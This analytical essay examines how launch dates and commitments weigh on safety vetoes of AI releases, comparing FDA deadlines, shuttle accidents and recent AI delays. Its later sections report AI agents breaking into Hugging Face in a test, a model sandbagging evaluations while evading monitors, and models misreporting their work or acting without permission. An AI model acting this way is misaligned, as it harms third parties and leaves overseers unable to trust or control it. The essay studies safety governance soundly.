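AI developers also reserve computing power years ahead. Anthropic's customers can reduce their use fairly quickly, but the company has made long-term commitments to cloud services and leased equipment. These commitments are estimated at $750 billion in Mills's article and $900.9 billion in a later EconoTimes report. The figures may count different obligations or come from different versions of the prospectus.

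PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) estimates that OpenAI has committed to computing costs of $15 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2027 and $80 billion in 2028. It projects 2028 revenue of about $62 billion, about $18 billion less than that year's computing costs alone. These are projections, and OpenAI could earn more than expected or renegotiate some of the contracts.

A computing contract obliges a developer to pay its supplier, but it doesn't fix a launch date. The developer could pay with sales of an older model, a loan or money from investors, and strong sales later in the year can make up for a delayed launch.

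Reviewers can easily count the cost of a delay twice. Suppose a developer owes $10 billion for computing next quarter and expects revenue of $12 billion if a new model launches on time, or $9 billion if it launches a quarter late. The delay costs $3 billion in revenue. The developer owes the $10 billion in both cases, so reviewers should not add it to the cost of the delay.

The bill matters if the delay would leave the developer unable to pay it. Ignoring other expenses, a developer with $5 billion in the bank could cover the $1 billion shortfall, while one with no savings would default. Some of Anthropic's agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. The company warned that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults under other agreements, bring forward debt repayments and threaten its access to computing. When agreements are linked in this way, a $1 billion shortfall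 could cause a much larger loss, which would count as part of the cost of a veto.

Anthropic did not seem close to that point in late 2026. Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion before the share sale and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a six-week delay reduced revenue by 5% while it lasted, Anthropic would lose about $390 million, or 0.3% of that cash. That is more than the commitments in the worked example, but it would not force the company to choose between a safety delay and paying its suppliers.

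During a delay, the developer can still use its computers to run existing models, train another one or finish the safety tests. It loses more if it has reserved capacity for a surge of new customers and can't find another use for that capacity.

Computing commitments are likely to influence reviews more gradually than a launch event does. Executives who need revenue to grow every quarter may plan more releases and leave less time for each review. The schedule for any one model would then look ordinary, and its reviewer could not point to a penalty clause or an announced date. Outsiders would find it hard to tell how much of the schedule was due to the computing bill and how much to competition.

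### Apple's advertisements for Siri

Advertising can create obligations to people who have never negotiated with the company. In June 2024, Apple demonstrated a more capable version of its voice assistant, Siri, and it advertised the new features when it launched the iPhone 16 that September. According to Tsai's *Delayed Siri Features Settlement* (2026), Apple delayed the features in March 2025 and withdrew the advertisements after running them for several months.

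Buyers who had paid for phones partly because of promised features that had not arrived sued Apple, accusing it of false advertising and unfair competition. In May 2026, Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle the case. The settlement does not establish that Apple broke the law.

The settlement covers people in the United States who bought an iPhone 15 Pro, 15 Pro Max or any iPhone 16 between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025, according to *Apple Intelligence Settlement* (Levine, 2026). Claims opened in September 2026 and buyers had until 21 December to apply, according to *Apple settlement could mean a payout for some iPhone owners* (Revell, 2026). They could receive $25 for each phone, or as much as $95 depending on the final calculation. At $25 each, $250 million would cover 10 million phones before legal fees.

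Apple's spending on advertisements that had already run was sunk by March 2025, but its legal costs still depended partly on what it did next. Some buyers might have sued either way, but releasing the features that month would probably have weakened their case. If, for example, Apple would have paid $50 million in legal costs after a release and $250 million after a delay, only the $200 million difference would count as a cost of delay. Releasing features that worked badly could also have led to new claims, which would reduce the difference.

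Apple delayed the features because they weren't ready, and no safety veto was involved. The case still helps estimate what a veto could cost after a similar campaign. It also shows that a company can delay features after months of advertising them, though Apple had a profitable phone to sell in the meantime. A start-up that had advertised its only product might have found that decision much harder.

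AI subscriptions carry less of this risk than phones. A customer who pays by the month can cancel if a promised model doesn't appear and loses little money. A company that signs a three-year contract because a salesperson promised the next model is more like the iPhone buyers, because it has paid for something it can't easily give back.

The cost of misleading advertising grows with every sale, unlike the cost of missing a launch date, which jumps on that day. At $25 a phone, another million buyers would add $25 million to the claims. Reviewers who find a possible fault can limit this cost before deciding on the release by asking the company to stop advertising the model while they investigate.

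## What fixed dates did to safety reviews in drug approval and spaceflight

The evidence on rushed AI releases comes mostly from single launches, and often from anonymous sources. In drug approval, by contrast, researchers can count and compare hundreds of decisions. There are only a few spaceflight accidents to study, but official investigators questioned the decision-makers, some under oath.

### Deadlines for reviewing new drugs

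A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose reviewers judge whether it is safe and works. Before 1992, the reviewers had no binding time limit, and critics complained that they took too long to approve drugs. Congress then passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more staff, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. The deadlines were six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement on existing treatments, and 12 months for the rest. The 12-month deadline became ten months in 1997.

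The FDA promised to decide on 90% of applications on time. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. No law required the agency to meet the deadlines, but missing too many could have cost it tens of millions of dollars in fees. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) points out that a missed deadline is visible to anyone and penalized quickly, while the damage from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear.

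A study of 1,034 FDA drug approvals from 1950 to 2008 tested whether review deadlines affected when drugs were approved. For each month of a review, it estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug that it had not yet approved. With a six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month the rate had dropped to roughly a twelfth of its peak. Before 1992, there was no peak at six months. For standard drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month under the 12-month deadline and moved to the tenth month when the deadline changed to ten months. It is hard to explain this pattern by anything except the deadlines.

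Once the deadline had passed, the FDA had less reason to hurry because a late drug no longer counted towards the agency's target. A developer that has already missed its public launch date is in a similar position.

### Drugs approved just before the deadline

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) tested whether drugs approved in this rush later had more safety problems by comparing drugs approved shortly before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. They counted a safety problem as severe if the drug left the market for safety reasons or received a black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label.

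The FDA could not reproduce their numbers and found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said the agency's records had missed others. He then published corrected figures for 1993 to 2005. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. The original figures were 14% and 3%, so the correction reduced the ratio from nearly five to three. A few missing warnings mattered so much because the corrected percentages amount to only about 13 drugs approved near a deadline and 11 others.

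Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of the FDA's drug centre, raised a different objection, that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. In Carpenter's corrected data, only 28% of approvals came near the deadline.

The two sides may have measured review time from different starting points. The FDA can send an application back to the company, and a new deadline applies when the company resubmits it. The 2012 paper counts months from the first submission, so a drug approved on the last day of its second round would usually fall in the comparison group. If the 2008 study did the same, some of its comparison drugs had gone through two reviews. Part of the difference in safety would then come from the second review rather than from haste in the final weeks of the first.

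In the 2012 paper, Carpenter and colleagues examined 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. They adjusted for each drug's novelty, priority status and the disease it treated, as well as the company's experience and the year of submission. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with other drugs. They also had more safety alerts.

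An odds ratio of 3.27 would raise a 5% risk to about 15%, because it multiplies the odds (5 to 95) rather than the risk itself. The figure for withdrawals is very imprecise because few drugs are withdrawn. Its standard error implies that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 32. The evidence that near-deadline drugs had more problems is therefore much better than the evidence on how many more they had.

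### Did the deadline cause the problems?

Drugs were not randomly assigned to approval months. A drug that raises difficult questions may take reviewers until the last weeks before the deadline, and may also be more likely to harm patients later, however carefully the FDA reviews it.

Carpenter and colleagues tried to address this by matching near-deadline drugs to similar drugs approved at other times. They also compared them with drugs that had spent a similar time in review before the deadlines existed, and this comparison supported the same conclusion. If long reviews were only a sign of difficult drugs, the older group should have had similar problems. But matching can account only for recorded differences, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded ones could remain. Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist who had answered the 2008 study for the agency, and two co-authors also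 disputed the later analysis (Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*).

Some evidence also suggests how a deadline could do harm. Near the end of a review, the FDA settles the wording of the label and consults advisory committees of outside experts about difficult drugs. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried that deadlines encouraged a "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process". Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. The evidence that this happened especially in the last two months was weaker, and was statistically significant in only one of their two models.

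If hurried labeling was the main problem, the FDA could have listed many of the risks in later black-box warnings on the original labels, and those drugs needed a few more weeks of review rather than a refusal. The deadlines also gave patients new treatments sooner, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm.

### The night before Challenger

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one booster rocket, past the two rubber O-rings meant to seal it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, used testimony from those involved to reconstruct what happened the evening before the launch.

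NASA had called off a launch on 27 January because of high winds and planned to try again at 9:38 the next morning, when forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C). Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that the cold rubber O-rings would seal the joints too slowly. On a conference call on the evening of the 27th, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight.

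At first, the objection worked as a veto. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not recommend launching over Thiokol's objections. Thiokol's managers asked to confer in private and took about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the final decision, and Thiokol told NASA that it now recommended launching.

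Nobody had obtained new data about the cold, although the managers had given more weight to old tests in which damaged O-rings still sealed. But the burden of proof had changed. Marshall normally made Thiokol defend its claim that the boosters were ready. Lund testified that on that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and he did not notice the reversal until days later. Boisjoly described the same reversal.

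The engineers could not have met the new standard. Soot had blown past a seal on the 53°F flight, but a smaller amount had also done so on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly had no figures to show how much the cold added to the risk. The evidence could not prove either that the boosters would fail or that they were safe, which under the usual rule would have meant no launch. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, remarked that anyone who had "proved" all the joints would fail would have been wrong, since five held on the day of the accident.

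### What the schedule contributed

In the first call that afternoon, Thiokol had suggested waiting until noon or later. A few hours' delay would have mattered little, but Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, was worried about the flights NASA could lose over a winter. Although the engineers were asking about one cold morning, a minimum of 53°F would be a new launch rule, proposed on the eve of a launch after 24 successful flights. Mulloy testified that it might have kept the shuttle on the ground until April.

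NASA flew nine missions in 1985, scheduled 15 for 1986 and published a plan for 24 a year by 1990. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, found that promises to customers had turned into pressure to fly a certain number of missions on time, and that this pressure "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns". It found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pushed for the launch, and it rejected a rumour that the White House wanted a live link with the crew during the president's State of the Union address. It concluded that Thiokol, the booster contractor, had dropped its objection to launching at the urging of NASA's Marshall center, to please a major customer.

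The crowded schedule also left less time to learn from each flight. NASA held Challenger's formal readiness review on 15 January, while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days after the review, inspectors found O-ring erosion in the previous shuttle's boosters.

Another problem besides the schedule was that Marshall's managers did not tell the officials who made the final launch decision that Thiokol had objected. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched had they known all the facts. It also found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the conference call. Withholding information may have been enough to defeat the objection even without the change in the burden of proof.

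The Centaur booster is a clearer example of a fixed date displacing a safeguard. NASA planned to use it in May 1986 to send two spacecraft towards Jupiter. If NASA missed the launch period, it would have to wait a year for the planets to line up again, so a short delay could have been almost as bad as a long one. Engineers had designed safety improvements for a later military version, but the programme left these out of the first two boosters because it was rushing to meet the launch date. After the Challenger accident stopped all shuttle flights, NASA set aside more than $75 million to add improvements to those two boosters.

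### Columbia and the foam

The shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. During the launch 16 days earlier, a piece of foam insulation had come off the fuel tank and struck the wing. The shuttle's original design rules did not allow the tank to shed such debris, but foam came off on most flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced how NASA came to accept the foam loss.

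When a large piece of foam came off in 1983, NASA recorded an anomaly, which meant that someone had to resolve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers declared it resolved after workers had repaired the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, though their paperwork did not mention fixing the foam. After a worse case in 1992, one NASA office called the damage an "accepted flight risk" two days before the next launch. Another decided that the foam was not a safety issue. These were different judgements by NASA's own definitions, because an accepted risk is still a threat, but either one allowed the shuttle to keep flying.

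The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually come to treat a departure from the rules as normal. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) applies the term to the losses of both Challenger and Columbia. Before Challenger, the O-ring problem had led to a formal launch restriction, which Mulloy waived for six flights in a row.

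Each safe landing was weak evidence that the foam was harmless, though it seemed to confirm it. The board identified six flights before Columbia's last that had lost foam from the same part of the tank. If every such loss had a one-in-seven chance of destroying the shuttle, there would have been about a 40% chance that all six landed safely.

In October 2002, foam from that part of the tank hit a booster during a launch of the shuttle Atlantis. NASA was then working towards a fixed goal of launching Node 2, a connecting module for the International Space Station, in early 2004. The board concluded that this goal encouraged managers to keep flying after the Atlantis strike. NASA had begun accepting foam damage some twenty years earlier, so the goal cannot explain why it started. But stopping to redesign the foam in late 2002 would have put the Node 2 launch date at risk, which made it harder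 to question the old assumption that foam damage was acceptable.

NASA's image analysts noticed the foam strike on Columbia on the second day of the flight, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight*. The board found that management's belief that foam could not hurt the shuttle and the need to keep to the schedule outweighed engineers' concerns.

Admiral Harold Gehman, chairman of the Columbia accident board, said that every manager had denied any schedule pressure, while the workers all reported a lot of it (Cowing 2003, *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*). The managers may have been sincere, because someone who sets a date may not feel the pressure that the people who have to meet it do. For the same reason, an AI executive's assurance that a launch date did not affect testing is weaker evidence than the testers' own account.

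### Starliner

Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts to the space station on 5 June 2024 in its first test with a crew. NASA had planned a flight of eight to 14 days, but problems with the propulsion system stretched it to 93, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026). Starliner came back without the astronauts, who returned the following March in a SpaceX capsule. In February 2026, NASA published an investigation and put the flight in its most serious category of mishap, which also includes Challenger and Columbia.

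NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that more than 30 launch attempts had produced "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue", Michigan Public (2026) reported. This was a different problem from a fixed date. A postponement gives reviewers more time, but after many postponements people may be tired of delay and reluctant to ask for more. The worked example leaves out this cumulative effect, since it treats each delay as a separate decision.

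Investigators also concluded that wider goals, including keeping two companies able to carry crews, had influenced engineering and operational decisions, according to WOGX's *Boeing Starliner*. Isaacman acknowledged internal pressure to keep Boeing on track and said NASA should have declared a serious mishap earlier. Having two companies is a sensible goal, partly for safety, and it has no deadline. But a decision against Starliner threatened that goal, so the goal could influence reviewers much as a commitment to a customer would.

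Having a second company also made it easier for NASA to refuse. SpaceX could bring the astronauts home, so NASA did not have to choose between using a doubtful capsule and leaving them without a way back. OpenAI planned to launch an older version of GPT-4o if the new one failed its tests, which would have helped its reviewers in a similar way.

### How AI releases compare

The FDA's lack of time applies most directly to AI. An AI developer often has to finish its safeguards at the end of a review, as the FDA does with drug labels. But a launch date should push reviewers harder towards approval than the FDA's deadlines did, because the FDA can meet a deadline by refusing a drug, while a company can meet a launch date only by releasing something. Carpenter and colleagues left rejected drugs out of their study, so it is unknown whether the deadlines also led the FDA to refuse good ones.

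The burden of proof may matter even more for AI than it did for Challenger. Thiokol's engineers had inconclusive evidence because the morning was unusually cold, but AI developers often face such uncertainty under ordinary conditions, as when Anthropic could show neither that its models were dangerous in biology nor that they were safe. In such cases, the outcome depends largely on whether someone has to prove danger or safety. OpenAI's precautionary classification of GPT-5.3-Codex kept the burden on proving safety.

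Organizations gradually come to accept a known fault over a series of releases, and AI companies sometimes release models within weeks of each other. If a model with a known weakness causes no visible disaster, its developer can easily accept the same weakness in the next one. NASA could inspect its shuttles after they returned and count the marks on the tiles, an average of 143 per flight, but an AI developer may never learn how many people misused a model.

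The three fields differ most in how far a wrong approval can be undone. Nobody can call back a shuttle once its boosters are burning. A regulator can withdraw a drug, but only after patients have taken it. A developer can switch off an AI model on its own servers within hours. If this cut the harm in the worked example from $2 billion to $200 million, the break-even probability after commitments would rise from 6% to 60%, and approving the model at a 4% risk would be easy to defend.

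A reviewer who approves a doubtful model because the company can withdraw it later is assuming that someone will notice any harm quickly, that most of it will not already have happened, and that the company will be willing to act. By then, customers will be using the model, so withdrawing it may be more disruptive, and therefore harder, than postponing the launch would have been.

A company that publishes a model's weights has no second chance to veto the release, so the harm stays at $2 billion and the break-even probability at 6%. The reviewer's position is closer to that of Thiokol's engineers on the night of 27 January, because the decision can't be reversed the next day.

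## Releases that were delayed or cancelled

Launch dates and partner commitments do not always override safety objections. Microsoft and OpenAI have each stopped a release after setting a date and making commitments to partners. Their ability to do this depended on how firm the date was, what they had promised and what they could still launch.

### A laptop launch without its main feature

In May 2024, Microsoft announced Copilot+ PCs, a new class of laptops that it and several other manufacturers would start selling on 18 June. One of the main attractions was Recall, which took a picture of the screen every few seconds so that users could search for anything they had seen. Security researchers who tried early versions found that Recall stored the text from these pictures, potentially including private messages and bank details, in a database that malicious software could easily copy.

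Microsoft first promised to add encryption to Recall and leave it off unless the user turned it on. On 13 June 2024, five days before the laptops went on sale, it removed Recall from the launch. Volunteers who test unfinished versions of Windows got the feature that November, and Microsoft began releasing it generally in April 2025, about ten months late.

Microsoft had announced an exact date for Recall, advertised it and involved other manufacturers, so commitments do not rule out a late withdrawal. But most of these commitments concerned the laptops, which went on sale on time. Microsoft could add Recall later through a software update, and no manufacturer had to hold back its stock.

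In the worked example, stopping the release costs $120 million and the break-even probability is 6%. If all the danger came from one feature, and holding back only that feature cost a tenth as much, the break-even probability would be 0.6%. A reviewer who put the risk at 1% would hold back the feature if possible, but would approve the whole product if the only alternative were to stop the release.

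Microsoft also delayed Recall before the first Copilot+ laptops went on sale on 18 June, so buyers could have known it was missing. Apple, by contrast, had sold iPhones for months on the promise of new Siri features before delaying them.

The researchers had published their findings, so launching Recall unchanged would probably have damaged trust in the laptops too. Microsoft was already under political pressure over security, and its president, Brad Smith, was testifying in Congress about earlier security failures on the day the company withdrew Recall. An internal reviewer with the same evidence but no publicity might have found it much harder to get the feature removed.

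### OpenAI's open-weight model

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI twice postponed the release of its first open-weight language model in years. In June, Altman moved it to later in the summer because researchers had achieved something "unexpected and quite amazing". That delay was meant to improve the product and had nothing to do with safety.

OpenAI postponed the model a second time on Friday 11 July, when people expected its release the following week. Altman said OpenAI needed to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" and did not know how long this would take, Samaa TV reported. He explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back".

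OpenAI had a competitive reason to hurry. On the day of the second postponement, Moonshot AI launched Kimi K2, another open-weight model, which reportedly beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several programming tests. OpenAI waited anyway, but it had little else to lose. Downloads would be free, so it lost no direct sales, and after June it had promised the public only a release later in the summer. It kept that promise, publishing the model as gpt-oss on 5 August, about three weeks after the expected date.

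At the launch, OpenAI said it had fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Even these versions stayed below its High threshold. A few months earlier, OpenAI had reportedly run this kind of test only on older models. It is unclear how much of this work happened during the delay, or whether anyone inside the company had formally objected to the July date.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

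On 14 October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. The same day, OpenAI introduced a council of eight outside experts on wellbeing, which could advise the company but had no veto.

OpenAI missed the December date. Fidji Simo, its applications chief, said the company wanted to get better at estimating users' ages first, and expected to launch the feature in the first quarter of 2026. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the council unanimously opposed the plan in January. Its members worried that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would get past the age check. At one point, the age-estimation system had classified about 12% of minors as adults.

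In March, OpenAI postponed adult mode again, this time saying it wanted to work on improvements that mattered to more users. Later that month, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely and wanted more research on the effects of sexual conversations and emotional attachment.

OpenAI therefore missed two public dates without any obvious contractual penalty, and ChatGPT stayed on sale. It is unclear whether the advisers' objection stopped the feature. They objected after OpenAI had missed the first date, and the company's initial explanation in March was about priorities. If adult mode had become less valuable to OpenAI (a fall in *B*), the company might have dropped it even with the advisers' approval. The problem with the age check better explains the first delay, since OpenAI cited the problem at the time and the feature depended on the check.

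### Astra, slowed and then restricted

OpenAI had not announced a release date for Astra when it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August. Astra had performed so well in tests over the previous few days that OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity capability. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

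The phrase "cannot rule out" puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. OpenAI's testers needed only enough evidence to make the danger plausible, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that Challenger's boosters would fail. The testers also had a written threshold, so nobody had to argue from scratch that extra safeguards were worth the delay.

Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* that the timing of the release was unclear when OpenAI announced the slowdown, so outsiders can't calculate how late Astra was. OpenAI said on 1 September that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it first announced the slowdown.

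Some of the work during that time followed from an incident earlier in the summer, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Afterwards, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer.

OpenAI also built a test based on the incident, in which a model could attack surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. The company reported that its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of prohibited cybersecurity requests that used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

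OpenAI then released Astra in stages, starting with businesses so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that OpenAI initially blocked advanced functions such as creating exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws). As with Recall, the company could hold back the most worrying functions and sell the rest, although the model would still have the blocked abilities and users might find a way to unlock them.

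OpenAI mostly put the review before the public commitment. It told customers that Astra would come "soon" only when it also announced that it considered the safeguards sufficient. However, it was still running a new round of red teaming on 1 September, two days before the release. Delaying the model because of a bad result in those two days would have disappointed people who had just learned to expect it. Some companies were probably expecting it already, since OpenAI quoted early users at Harvey and the trading firm Jane Street at launch.

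The delay did not resolve every concern. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers told it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes went unnoticed during sabotage tasks. But OpenAI said the model was less likely to break security restrictions overall. It released Astra with this weakness and promised further research. Constellation Research judged at the time, in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' pace of releases.

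### GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelled

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had aimed to launch in October (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The model was better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But in internal tests it was worse at reporting accurately what it had and hadn't done, and at asking the user's permission before acting. It sometimes used outside tools and services without permission when this might be unsafe.

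Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The company confirmed the cancellation after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain gave the *Journal* an interview, so OpenAI was willing to explain its decision, but it is unclear when or whether the company would have announced it without the *Journal*'s report.

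The cancellation came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where Altman was due to give the main speech. The event probably did not depend on this one model, although the timing makes it look as if OpenAI gave up its centrepiece for safety. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the company had planned to announce a new version of Astra there, and the October target suggests that a full launch at the conference was unlikely. AFP also expected OpenAI to make several announcements at the event.

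Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra immediately probably had only modest value, because customers already had recent models. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and followed it with GPT-6 Sol and Luna only the week before, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Testers could also compare the new version with GPT-6 Astra, which let them show that it had become worse without having to prove how much harm it would cause.

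OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation, when it introduced GPT-6.2 Astra. If GPT-6.1 would otherwise have come out in October, customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for an improved Astra. In the meantime, OpenAI also published test documentation for a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, so it did not abandon the whole 6.1 series.

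The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a similar weakness. It scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, took the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI was losing ground. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so good results were less reliable evidence of how it would behave in ordinary use.

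GPT-6.1 may have been much more deceptive than GPT-6.2, in which case OpenAI could have applied the same standard to both. Or OpenAI may have accepted more risk with GPT-6.2. Outsiders would need both models' scores on the same tests to tell which happened.

### What made stopping affordable

No company published an estimate of what its delay cost, so the table compares the commitments and the alternatives.

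| Release | Public date | Problem | Already committed | What could go ahead | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 18 June 2024 | Records of the screen were easy to steal | Advertising and laptops from several manufacturers | The laptops | General release from April 2025 |
| Open-weight model | Later in summer 2025, expected in mid-July | OpenAI wanted more tests before an irreversible step | A public promise | OpenAI's other models | Release on 5 August 2025 |
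| Adult mode | December 2025, then early 2026 | Weak age checks and fears of emotional dependence | A public promise | ChatGPT without the feature | Shelved in March 2026 |
| Astra | None before the slowdown | Possible Critical cybersecurity capability | Some early use by customers | Older models, then Astra with restrictions | Staged release from 3 September 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | None | Deception and unauthorised actions | An internal October target | The conference and GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 |

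In three of the five cases, the company delayed a release despite having announced a date. But only Microsoft had promised a particular day, and it still launched the laptops that day. OpenAI had announced a season for its open-weight model, and a month and later a quarter for adult mode. A company that misses a loose date doesn't have to cancel a hall booking or send an audience home, so the loss is smaller and builds up more gradually than in the worked example.

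In every case, the company still had something to sell or present, which probably helps explain more of the decisions than the lack of a public date does. OpenAI's plan to fall back on an earlier version of GPT-4o would also have left it with something to sell or present. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI had to give up its only product, pay a known contractual penalty or cancel a major event in any of the five cases.

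Irreversible harm was the stated reason only for the open-weight delay. A release doesn't have to be irreversible for a company to delay or cancel it, since Microsoft could have updated Recall after launch and OpenAI could have switched off GPT-6.1 Astra on its own servers. Some of the damage would still have been permanent, because Microsoft could not have recovered a user's stolen passwords and OpenAI could not have undone everything an agent had already done in other people's accounts.

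The cases therefore contradict the claim that any commitment makes a veto unusable. They are consistent with the weaker claim that companies stop releases more readily when they have little to lose by doing so. But they can't establish it, because a fair test would also need cases of similar faults in products whose makers had much more to lose by waiting.

### Incidents and government attention

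The Hugging Face breach may explain the two Astra decisions better than how little there was to lose by stopping. It was one of several incidents that summer. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the breach had started a broader change in how AI companies thought about building more powerful models safely.

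Such incidents can change a reviewer's estimate of *p*. Before the breach, reviewers might have considered it a minor fault if an agent exceeded its instructions in a test. Afterwards, they knew that the same tendency could lead to a real break-in. GPT-6.1 Astra failed on the kind of behaviour that OpenAI had just spent weeks trying to reduce, so releasing it would have been awkward whatever the company had promised.

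The government had asked OpenAI to stage the release of GPT-5.6 that June, and it was drafting a process for reviewing models before release when OpenAI slowed Astra. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the slowdown. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without permission.

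Political attention can change a developer's calculation even if nobody asks for a delay, although the timing does not show that OpenAI cancelled the model to please the government. In the worked example, a developer that expected to bear only a quarter of the harm had a break-even probability of 24% after its commitments. If public anger and the threat of regulation raise its share to half, the figure falls to 12%, and the developer will stop some releases that it would previously have approved.

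Recall also fits this explanation, given the published research and the hearing in Congress. The open-weight delay fits it less well, because it came a year before the incidents of summer 2026 and the reason OpenAI gave applies to any published weights.

Attention and the ease of stopping a release can both contribute to a company's decision to stop one. Future releases could help show how much each matters. If companies keep stopping models that have no public date after the attention has faded, the ease of stopping is probably important. If they stop models only after scandals, attention probably matters more. Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 doesn't settle the question because it followed the same incidents.

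### Objections that leave no record

The known cases are a biased sample. Suppose reviewers privately object to 20 releases. They drop 15 of the objections because the company has already announced a date or signed customers. They persist with the other five, and the company stops those releases. If outsiders hear only about those five, every objection they know of has succeeded, even though reviewers dropped three quarters of their objections.

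Abandoned objections are especially hard to find because people can drop them without misconduct. A tester may mention a doubt in a meeting, hear that the launch is on Tuesday and decide to raise it again for the next version. If nobody writes this down, an investigator will later find only a record that the release was cleared. Most of what is known about the rushed testing of GPT-4o came from people who spoke anonymously to a newspaper.

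The public cases are also biased in the other direction, because a company that stops a model before telling anyone about it has no launch to cancel publicly and little reason to announce the decision. The decision to stop GPT-6.1 Astra could have stayed private if the *Journal* had not reported it. Quiet cancellations are probably the easiest for a company to make, so the five public cases may understate how often a veto works when a company has made few commitments. Without a record of both kinds of decision, nobody can work out what share of objections succeed.

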